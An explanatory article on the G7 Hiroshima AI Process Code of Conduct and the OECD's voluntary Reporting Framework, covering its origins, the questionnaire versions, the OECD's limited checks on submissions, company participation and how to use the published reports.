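# How the OECD publishes company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

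## The G7 code and the portal built to report on it

The G7's leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence, at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. That October they issued a voluntary Code of Conduct, a list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report publicly on how they apply the code through a questionnaire called the Reporting Framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the questionnaire at the G7's request and publishes the answers in full on OECD.AI, its website for AI policy. Taking part is voluntary, and each organisation writes its own report.

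### The G7, the OECD and OECD.AI

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The presidency passes to another country each year (Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026), and the group has no permanent secretariat. Leaders can issue statements without one, but for a questionnaire, somebody has to collect the forms and keep the website running after each presidency ends.

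The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, best known for its economic statistics, tax rules and PISA school tests. It dates its AI policy work from 2016 (OECD, 2024). In May 2019 its member countries adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD calls this the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later the leaders of the G20 endorsed principles that drew on it. The OECD launched its OECD.AI website in 2020. According to *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the site is meant to help policymakers, researchers, businesses and civil society put the principles into effect.

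The G7 involved the OECD from the start. At Hiroshima, the leaders told their ministers to set up the process in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that dates from 2020 and formed a partnership with the OECD in July 2024. The G7 later presented its code as an extension of the OECD AI Principles. Some of the same people also work on both the OECD's digital policy and the G7 process. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese minister responsible for communications, has chaired both the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process.

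### The Code of Conduct

In their slides *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, Teramura and Iida (2025) trace the process to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023 and listed concerns about generative AI, including copyright, transparency and disinformation. Three weeks later in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders adopted much of that list and asked for discussions by the end of the year. On 30 October 2023 the leaders published the code with a set of guiding principles and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework around them (G7, 2023). The ministers completed it on 1 December. The framework consists of the code, an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and a programme of joint projects.

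The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is written for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The G7 governments set no threshold of size or computing power for "advanced", which respondents to the later questionnaire noticed. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse the code.

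Under the code's 11 actions, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life (action 1), watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2), and publish what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for (3). They should share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers (4), adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management (5), and protect their systems, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), against theft and intrusion (6). Action 7 covers watermarks and other ways to tell users that AI produced something. The next three are research on safety and social risks (8), AI projects on problems such as climate change, health and education (9), and work on international technical standards (10). Action 11 covers the quality of training data and the protection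 of personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 spelled out some of these actions in much more detail than others. Under action 1 it names particular dangers for developers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. For action 10 it gives only a single paragraph of encouragement. Action 3 concerns public reports about a particular AI system, which a developer publishes when it releases the system. These are different from reports under the Reporting Framework, which describe an organisation's practices more broadly, including whether it publishes action 3 reports.

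The G7 governments meant the code to guide organisations while governments developed more lasting rules. The code contains no penalties, but in it the G7 members undertook to develop tools, in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, to help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying out the actions. The Reporting Framework fulfils that commitment.

Support for the process has spread well beyond the G7. Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024, and by March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Membership commits a government to supporting the spirit of the code but places no duty on that country's companies.

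### The Trento mandate and the task force

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made adoption of the code one of its priorities. The G7's digital ministers met in Trento on 15 March and attached an annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, to their declaration. The annex set out their plan to "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code after voluntarily committing to it. They wanted to foster accountability in AI development and understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". The G7's working group on digital matters then asked the OECD to develop the tools, and the leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia in June.

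"Monitoring" is a strong word for what followed. Nobody gained a power to inspect a laboratory or demand documents from a company that had not volunteered. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, with advice from a task force whose 17 members it lists in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*:

- from the United States, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with the London-based Google DeepMind as a separate entry;
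- from Europe, the companies iGenius, Leonardo and Mistral AI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French national metrology laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management;
- from Japan, NEC and NTT, and from Canada, OpenText.

Fourteen of the 17 entries are companies, so many of the firms that would later answer the questions had helped to shape them. This had practical advantages, because developers know which questions they can answer and a voluntary scheme fails if they stay away. But the companies also had an interest in questions they could answer comfortably, and only one of the other three members, SaferAI, came from civil society. The membership list alone does not show which effect was larger. Muneki Nemoto of NTT says in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that NTT joined the task force after the launch of the Hiroshima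 process, and that it regards the management of AI risk as an area for cooperation between firms rather than competition.

### What the pilot changed

The OECD tested the draft in the summer of 2024. The Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September. The OECD's own findings and the G7 ministers' joint statement (2024) both give 19 July as the first day, a discrepancy that does not affect the results.

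Twenty organisations in 10 countries took part. Five of the countries are G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the others are Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisation from France or Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups and research institutes. Consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing also took part, and a new reporting scheme could bring them business.

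The draft form in the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) has 53 numbered questions, in the order of the code's 11 actions, and pilot participants had to complete it in one session. G7 members agreed to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would speak freely.

The complaints were mostly about the work involved. In the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), the Secretariat (the OECD staff who run the scheme) counted 14 organisations that wanted repetitive questions merged and 13 that wanted more freedom in formatting, such as bullet points and links. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine wanted explanations of terms they found ambiguous, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six asked for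 a better fit with voluntary commitments AI companies had already made. Six wanted to know what would happen to their answers, and four of them were worried about exposing commercially sensitive information.

The Italian overview lists only plans, which were to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten the text, build a better online form and design a brand for participants. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (version 1, the questionnaire for the 2025 reports), has 39 questions under seven themes, down from 53 in the draft. That drop somewhat overstates how much the questionnaire was shortened, because some of the new questions combine several old ones. One of them covers the metrics an organisation uses for risk, the channels through which outsiders can report problems, and any rewards for doing so.

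The OECD did less about other requests from pilot participants. The final form has no word limits or glossary, and the OECD still asks organisations how they define "unreasonable risks", one of the terms participants had wanted it to explain. This makes reports harder to compare, because two companies can answer the same question using different definitions.

Some participants had asked for a choice of disclosure levels, such as full publication or release only as part of aggregate results, but the G7 did not offer one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Finalization of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), a notice of 26 December, that the G7 had settled the questionnaire and the operating procedure, and that in principle all responses would be public. The OECD's rules for the scheme provide for publication in full, so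 companies have to leave any secrets out of their answers. The public can read everything an organisation submits, but each organisation writes its answers knowing that competitors, customers and regulators will see them.

### The portal and its aims

The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, at an event it held with the French government. The OECD (2025) described it as the first global framework for companies to report on their efforts towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete a report, seven of them Japanese. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April and said it would accept others at any time after that.

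The portal, the set of web pages where all this happens, opened at transparency.oecd.ai. Its home page, the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, offered visitors two things to do. An organisation could submit a report through an online form, and it could save a draft and come back later, which the pilot form had not allowed. Everybody else could browse the reports that organisations had submitted. (Anyone who cites the old home page should check the date: it puts the launch on 7 February 2024, a year too early.)

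On the same page, the OECD said the reports should make organisations' measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare, and should help to identify and spread good practices. Publication alone gives some transparency, but for reports to be comparable, organisations have to understand the questions in the same way and answer them at a similar level of detail. To spread good practice, a report has to describe a method in enough detail for another organisation to copy it, and readers have to be able to find that description. The OECD has also said that a common framework could simplify reporting for organisations that operate in several jurisdictions, which would benefit the companies more than the public.

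At Trento, the ministers had also wanted to understand the impact and effectiveness of the code itself, but the OECD's stated aims for the portal do not include this. It would be hard to learn from such a questionnaire anyway, because a company's accurate description of its testing does not show whether it would have done the same tests if the G7 had never written a code.

The portal has moved to oecd.ai/transparency. By March 2026 the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page was directing participants in a new pilot there, and on 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire at the same address. The new version has a simpler form, meant to bring in smaller firms and organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. At the launch, the OECD (2026) again promised comparable information and the spread of good practices.

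## Preparing and submitting a report

According to the OECD's answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ), organisations of any size may report if they are from a country that belongs to the OECD or to GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The word "advanced" excludes few AI systems. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the OECD's definition of the systems covered as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. The OECD addressed its 2025 call to developers, but a consultancy and a preparatory school also reported that year.

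### From draft to submission

Companies do most of the work before opening the online form. The OECD provides the questionnaire as a Word file for staff to circulate and fill in, but accepts answers only through the portal, which also stores drafts. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, completing the form takes about three to four hours, depending on the information available and internal coordination.

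A short preparation time seems realistic only for a company that already has its answers. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes a longer process. An organisation appoints a coordinator, collects its existing policies and public statements, and decides whether to report on one model, one service or the whole organisation. The coordinator then asks departments for missing information, holds meetings and gets approval from management.

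Some companies have saved work by drawing on existing material. Microsoft's staff say in the handbook that they built on company documents, including its Frontier Governance Framework and its Responsible AI Transparency Report. Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, says that a generative AI model drafted the company's answers from public sources "within seconds" and that staff then checked them. Using public sources kept secrets out of the drafts, but it also means that such a report may contain little the company had not already published.

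Japan's communications ministry has published its own guide, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), with a glossary and advice on each part of the questionnaire. The examples in both the guide and the worksheet that accompanies the Tokyo handbook come from version 1 reports, so anyone filling in version 2.0 has to match the advice to the new questions.

The OECD requires an answer to every question, but the answer can be very short and need not describe a company's practices in any detail. Ema and colleagues advise organisations to write "Not yet implemented" or "Under consideration" instead of leaving a blank, and they consider "not applicable" acceptable where a question does not fit. Version 2.0 has a "not applicable" box for many questions and makes a few optional.

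When an organisation submits its report, it attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at that time. Version 1 of the questionnaire ended with this statement beside a tick-box. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no tick-box at the end, although the FAQ still requires the attestation. The attestation covers what the organisation believed when it submitted the report, so a company that drops a practice a month later has not made a false statement.

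Organisations can submit a report at any time, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in the next analytical review. Each organisation must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may request additional submissions in between.

### The two questionnaires

The OECD kept the seven sections of version 1 when it revised the questionnaire, and reduced the numbered questions from 39 to 31.

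| Section | Actions in the code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
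| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Version 1 consists almost entirely of open questions with text boxes for the answers. The only yes-or-no question is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Some questions need long answers. The one on information security, for example, has five parts, ranging from access to model weights to the detection of insider threats.

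The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* begins with the respondent's role. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products on them, and deployers put those products to use. An organisation ticks every role it has, and icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The question about sources of training data, for example, is only for model developers. Deployers' icon appears beside 22 of the 31 questions. In the Tokyo handbook, Microsoft's staff had suggested separate modules for the three roles, but the OECD kept a single form.

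Most questions now start with tick-boxes or a yes/no choice, followed by space for text, which probably makes the form easier to fill in than version 1. It is probably not much shorter, because it also has more than 40 lettered follow-up questions, though some apply only after a "yes".

The first question shows the difference. In version 1, the OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and left the rest to the respondent. In version 2.0, the organisation chooses from five boxes:

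- it keeps its own taxonomy or set of definitions;
- it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards;
- it follows outside frameworks, which it names;
- it consults outside experts or groups;
- it does something else, which it specifies.

In a free-text follow-up, 1A, the organisation then gives the thresholds at which severe risks count as "unreasonable" or, if it has no formal thresholds, explains how it makes such decisions. Readers can use the tick boxes to count how many organisations keep a risk taxonomy, whereas previously they had to interpret pages of prose. To judge the quality of a taxonomy, they still depend on what the organisation writes under 1A.

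Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. Organisations say whether they develop or deploy agents and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what it did. They can also select "Not currently implemented". Other boxes cover the risks of several agents interacting and ways to interrupt an agent during a task.

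Most questions have a field beneath them for the tools and metrics an organisation uses. Respondents can name entries from the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online directory, or propose additions to it. A company's testing is easier to copy if its report names the tool used than if it says only that the company tests its models.

The OECD also added a question on whether organisations publish statistics about how people use their AI. It removed the version 1 mentions of harmful bias, disinformation and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The nearest equivalents in version 2.0 are "fairness", "information integrity" and "societal or public benefits".

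### What the Secretariat checks

According to the FAQ, the Secretariat checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. It does not assess or verify the substance of the answers.

The OECD now also says in a disclaimer on the portal that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication". Read literally, this conflicts with the FAQ, because checking for blank answers and dead links is a kind of screening. The two statements are consistent if "content" means what an organisation says about its practices, which is the more plausible reading. Both were on the portal in June 2026, and researchers had already noted in 2025 that the OECD did not assess the answers. The latest FAQ, from June 2026, still has the title of the OECD's version 2.0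 pilot, so its wording may be out of date. In either case, the Secretariat's checks could find a broken link to a safety policy but could not establish whether the organisation follows that policy.

The disclaimer rules out personal and other sensitive information as well as company secrets. By submitting a report, organisations confirm that they have all the internal authorisations they need, and they accept responsibility for anything they disclose, even by accident.

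The OECD may request supporting information that it does not publish. Its FAQ gives no purpose for these requests, no procedure for protecting the information, and no commitment to check a report's claims against it.

### The HAIP Brand and delisting

An organisation that commits to the Code of Conduct and completes the questionnaire is listed on the HAIP Brand page, where the OECD shows participants' names, logos and reports. The brand's emblem has a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the form of a neural network. The listing is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices or AI systems nor a certificate that it complies with the code.

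The OECD may delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it fails to respond in time to a request for a complementary submission;
- it has acted out of line with its report, or its information was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground provides the FAQ's only sanction for a misleading report. The FAQ contains no procedure for investigating such a report, and since the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a customer or a former employee.

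The yearly update is not enforced automatically either. Ema and colleagues write in the handbook that the contact person receives a notice once a report has not changed for over a year, and that the report may be removed from the site if it still isn't updated. In November 2026 the portal still listed April 2025 reports from SoftBank and Preferred Networks and had no newer report from either company.

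### Why companies report, and what it costs them

The best evidence on companies' motives comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which draws on interviews in April and May 2025 with people at 11 of the first 19 participants. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and as individuals, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. The other eight participants, including Anthropic, did not take part. The findings therefore come mostly from large firms, and only from firms that had already decided to report.

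These companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they follow international norms. Others wrote for ministries and regulators, partly hoping to influence new rules. Companies that sell to other businesses tended to write more technical reports, which clients' engineers and compliance officers could use when choosing a supplier. Others wrote for consumers, shareholders and students looking for jobs, and tried to use plain language.

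Many interviewees also found the process useful internally, because departments had to agree on who was responsible for what. In the handbook, Kenta Oono of Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, says the company's business teams now have structured material for explaining AI governance to clients.

The effort needed to prepare a report depended on what a company had already written down. Some companies mostly rearranged public information, while others had to gather new data and prepare new documents. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to other departments. In their workshop slides, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) add that the first deadline clashed with the end of Japan's financial year in March. Interviewees were also unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and companies that both develop and use AI did not know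 which role to answer in.

None of this shows how much time or money reporting takes. Version 2.0 has an optional question about the staff time and annual expense of compliance activities, which may eventually provide figures. Small firms often lack the necessary knowledge as well as the staff. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model may not know how the supplier chose its data or reduced its risks.

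The sharpest disagreement was over ranking. At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, the researchers presented evaluation criteria with a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. They feared that crude scores would discourage companies from volunteering. Ema and colleagues came to share this concern. They argue that a fair assessment must account for differences in industry and culture, and that companies would start writing their reports to score well, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure loses its value once people aim at it).

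These are reasonable objections to a single league table, but Bogen and colleagues observe that companies may also resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They add that better performers gain little reputation from their reports if outsiders cannot tell them from weak ones. One participant in the Tokyo research said that the scheme needs a certain consistency between reports to stay credible.

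### Using a report for other regimes

Companies that face several sets of AI rules hope to do the compliance work only once. Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that compliance is harder when countries define risk and transparency differently, and that companies need a common framework and language. According to the Tokyo handbook, Japan's government plans to align its national guidelines with the Hiroshima process, which could make a report more useful under the country's 2025 AI Promotion Act.

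The most detailed comparison is with the European Union's AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps model developers comply with the Act. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with both in June 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions relate to requirements in the EU regime, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly.

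A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in a HAIP report. The figures do not show that a HAIP report would supply most of the evidence the EU requires, because CeSIA measured only how much of the questionnaire the EU rules cover. A questionnaire could match the rules closely on every point it raises and still omit most of what they require. The OECD's disclaimer also states that participation does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence with them.

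## The first publication in April 2025 and those that followed

On 30 November 2026, the portal listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. The OECD released 19 of them together in April 2025 and 31 together in October 2026. The other ten appeared one at a time, six later in 2025 and four in November 2026.

### The first 19 organisations

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the announcement of the first publication, names 19 organisations, one of which, Rakuten, is listed twice. Five are large American companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the business software firm Salesforce. Japan had seven participants, more than any other country: the technology companies Fujitsu and NEC, the telecoms companies KDDI, NTT and SoftBank, the online retailer Rakuten, and Preferred Networks. The participants also included the Israeli language model developer AI21 Labs, the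 Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the German software firm KYP.ai.

The other four were Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, a small Romanian firm called MGOIT, an American research and education service called West Lake, and a German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the consultancy states more than once that it does not develop AI, and it answers many questions with the advice it gives clients. Not all of the 19 reports fit the OECD's description of them as information on how organisations develop advanced AI systems.

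Fourteen of the 19 organisations were large, two were medium-sized (KYP.ai and the school) and three were micro-enterprises, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues that uses the OECD's size categories. Thirteen were from Japan or the United States. None was from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are also G7 members.

Most of the large companies had pledged in advance to submit a report. In February 2025 the OECD named 13 that had done so, and 12 of them were in the April release. Amazon, the exception, has a report dated 31 October.

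### Dating the first publication

The OECD's announcement gives the publication date only as "today", and accounts of the date differ. CAIDP gives 22 April and counts 17 organisations, leaving out MGOIT and West Lake. That date is probably too early, because both CAIDP and the OECD include Rakuten, whose report is dated 23 April on the portal. The OECD later placed the publication in April, as did Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Reporting Framework*. The OECD therefore most likely published the reports between 23 and 30 April, unless it added Rakuten to an announcement it had already posted.

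The individual reports are dated from 15 February, eight days after the launch, to 23 April. The portal labels these dates "Publication date", but they almost certainly show when organisations submitted their reports, since the OECD announced the first round as a single release, not one spread over two months. The times of day also suggest submission. Data Privacy and AI's report is marked 17:50 GMT on a Saturday, and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is marked 21:16 GMT on 15 April, the day of the deadline, which was after 11 pm in Paris.

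If so, 14 of the 19 organisations met the deadline, five of them on the last day. The OECD also included the five late reports, which came from SoftBank (one day late), Google and KDDI (three days), Fujitsu (seven days) and Rakuten (eight days).

### From 19 reports to 25

A report from TELUS Digital, an IT services subsidiary of TELUS, brought the total to 20 on 28 May 2025. The next four appeared on the portal in the autumn, from the Danish video software maker Milestone on 15 October, Amazon on 31 October, the industrial group Hitachi on 13 November and the Japanese AI company ABEJA on 18 November. A report from the Indian IT company Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December. Bogen and colleagues list 24 because their table omits Infosys.

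In April the OECD promised to analyse the reports by June, but the analysis came out on 25 September, as a working paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It covers 20 organisations, which matches the 19 from April plus TELUS Digital. On the portal, the OECD now describes the paper as an analysis of 25 reports, which cannot be right because the last five reports are all dated after the paper came out. The paper's findings do not cover Amazon, Hitachi or Infosys.

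### What the OECD found in 20 reports

Most of the paper's findings concern differences between organisations. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the paper, many organisations test their systems by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They combine measurements with expert judgement, and often use the OECD AI Principles or the EU's AI Act to classify risks. Developers of highly capable models have also set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods.

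Security practices were more alike. Organisations described using secure test environments, releasing systems gradually, filtering training data and moderating outputs. They also described ordinary cybersecurity measures such as encryption and penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. A few were also looking at security problems that artificial general intelligence might raise.

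How much an organisation told the public depended partly on its customers. Companies with consumer products published model or system cards, documents that describe what a system can do and how the developer tested it. Companies that sold to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders cannot see. Many organisations worked with universities and governments, but fewer had developed ties with civil society.

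The clearest gap was in provenance, or showing where content came from. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, through their policies or product design. Technical tools such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures were still rare outside some large firms, as the OECD also noted in its press release. Although nobody checked the answers, this finding is fairly credible because companies have little reason to understate what they do.

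Some of the OECD's broader conclusions are less well supported. It reports that investment in AI safety is growing, but one round of reports cannot show a trend unless organisations describe their own past spending. The OECD also claims in its summary that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception", but reports from twenty volunteers cannot establish that, particularly when the paper does not compare them with companies that did not report.

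The summary also includes participants' suggestions for the next questionnaire. The OECD adopted some of these, such as structured answers, in version 2.0.

### The second round

When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. Many were French start-ups, and the list also included the French language-model developer Mistral AI, the consultancies Capgemini and Sopra Steria, and the online fashion retailer Zalando.

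According to the OECD's post *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026), organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. All 31 are dated 2 October 2026 on the OECD's portal. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in 2025, and 15 from newcomers.

| Country | First round (2025) | Second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
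| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Other countries | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 31 |

France accounts for most of the growth. Its G7 presidency and the launch in Paris, at an event organised by Tech7, probably helped. The nine French participants include the freelancer marketplace Malt, the legal research company Jus Mundi, and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The new Canadian participants are the language model developer Cohere, the health technology company League, and OpenText, which had sat on the task force for version 1. There were still no reports from Britain or Italy.

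The pledges did not reliably predict which organisations would report. Only about 20 of the 31 organisations that reported were on the May list, and Mistral AI, Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando, which were on it, had still not reported by the end of November. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without having been on the list.

Four more reports followed in November 2026, from Odysai in France, Cognisant in Japan, SUHUL in the United States and By My Side Labs in South Korea. None of the four companies had been on the pledge list either. The OECD's analysis does not yet include them. *Governing agentic AI*, its second post on the new reports, published on 1 December, still uses the 31 reports from October.

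Organisations that missed the second round still have time to be included in the OECD's forthcoming analytical report. The earlier cut-off was 1 September, but in its November post the OECD gave a new one of 15 January 2027.

### One publication date for four months of submissions

For reports from April 2025, the "Publication date" on the portal shows roughly when a company finished its answers. In the second round, the date is 2 October 2026, when the OECD released the reports, so readers have to judge the age of a 2026 report by its reporting period, which is Q2 for 16 of the 31 reports and Q3 for the other 15.

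Since the OECD dates the first submissions to June, the Q2 reports were probably all submitted that month. If so, they were at least three months old when the public could first read them. A company that changed its testing or had a serious incident in August would not have mentioned it in a Q2 report. Anthropic's Q2 report and OpenAI's Q3 report appeared on the same day, but the companies may have written them months apart.

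Anyone citing a second-round report should therefore give the reporting period as well as the date. The period is an imperfect guide, because the portal lists NTT's first report, dated 11 April 2025, under Q1 but lists reports from TELUS and Preferred Networks with the same date under Q2.

Because the OECD released the reports together, no organisation could read its competitors' answers to the new questions on the portal before writing its own. Similar wording in two of the 31 reports is therefore less likely to come from copying.

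### Who returned and who did not

The 16 organisations that reported in both rounds are Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS. Google's inclusion is inferred from two unnamed rows in the portal's table. The row for 18 April 2025 is Google's, because Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the same date, so the other, an American row for Q2 2026, very probably is too.

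Nine organisations had not returned by 30 November 2026.

| Organisation | Country | Date of only report | On the May 2026 pledge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Lake | United States | 17 March 2025 | No |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 20 March 2025 | No |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | 11 April 2025 | Yes |
| KYP.ai | Germany | 14 April 2025 | Yes |
| SoftBank | Japan | 16 April 2025 | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | Canada | 28 May 2025 | No, but TELUS was |
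| Milestone | Denmark | 15 October 2025 | No |
| Amazon | United States | 31 October 2025 | Yes |
| ABEJA | Japan | 18 November 2025 | Yes |

All nine had passed the 12 months that the OECD allows between reports, ABEJA by less than two weeks. Five had pledged in May to report again, so they may just be late. TELUS Digital may have left the reporting to its parent company.

Most of the organisations that did return were late as well. Fourteen of the 16 first reported by 23 April 2025 and did not submit again until June 2026 or later, a gap of more than 13 months. Only Hitachi and Infosys, which joined near the end of 2025, kept within the year. The OECD is partly responsible, because it launched the new questionnaire more than a month after the first reports were due for renewal. It has also been inconsistent about how firm the rule is. In its 2025 and 2026 launch announcements, it described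 organisations only as "welcome" or "invited" to update their reports annually. So far it has treated the rule more like an invitation, and it has kept the old reports online.

Some of the organisations that helped design the questionnaire have never answered it. Eight of the 17 entries on the OECD's list of task force members have no report from either round: Databricks, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, iGenius, Leonardo, LNE, Meta, Mistral AI and SaferAI. Google DeepMind has no separate report, though Google's may cover it.

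It is unsurprising that LNE and SaferAI have not reported, because neither mainly develops AI. Meta's and Mistral AI's failure to report is harder to excuse, because both build the kind of large general-purpose models for which the G7 wrote the code, and both advised on the questions. Mistral AI has at least pledged to report, whereas Meta was not on the May list. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was not on the task force, has not reported either.

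## Finding, reading and comparing the reports

The portal lists all 60 reports in one table, newest first, with columns for organisation, country, reporting period and publication date. Visitors can browse by keyword, country or reporting period and open one report at a time. This is enough to find a particular company's report, but much less helpful for comparing how 44 organisations handle the same problem.

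### Searching, saving and citing

The OECD does not state next to the search function whether keywords match the text of the answers or only the entries in the table. If they match only the table, a reader looking for every organisation that mentions watermarking would have to open 60 pages. A reader can check by searching for "Red Teaming Network", a phrase from OpenAI's 2025 answers. If OpenAI's report does not appear, the search does not cover the answers.

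Organisations' names also vary between rounds. Anthropic is "Anthropic" in 2025 and "Anthropic PBC" in 2026, OpenAI becomes "OpenAI Opco, LLC", and Infosys drops "Limited". A spreadsheet that matches reports by exact name would treat each of these companies as two.

The portal has no visible option for downloading all the reports together, so researchers have to collect them one by one. A copy of Anthropic (2025) from the first portal is a ten-page PDF. Bogen and colleagues also give ten pages for this report, so their page counts probably come from such PDFs. On the present portal, readers can also save a fixed copy of a report by printing the page to a file from the browser.

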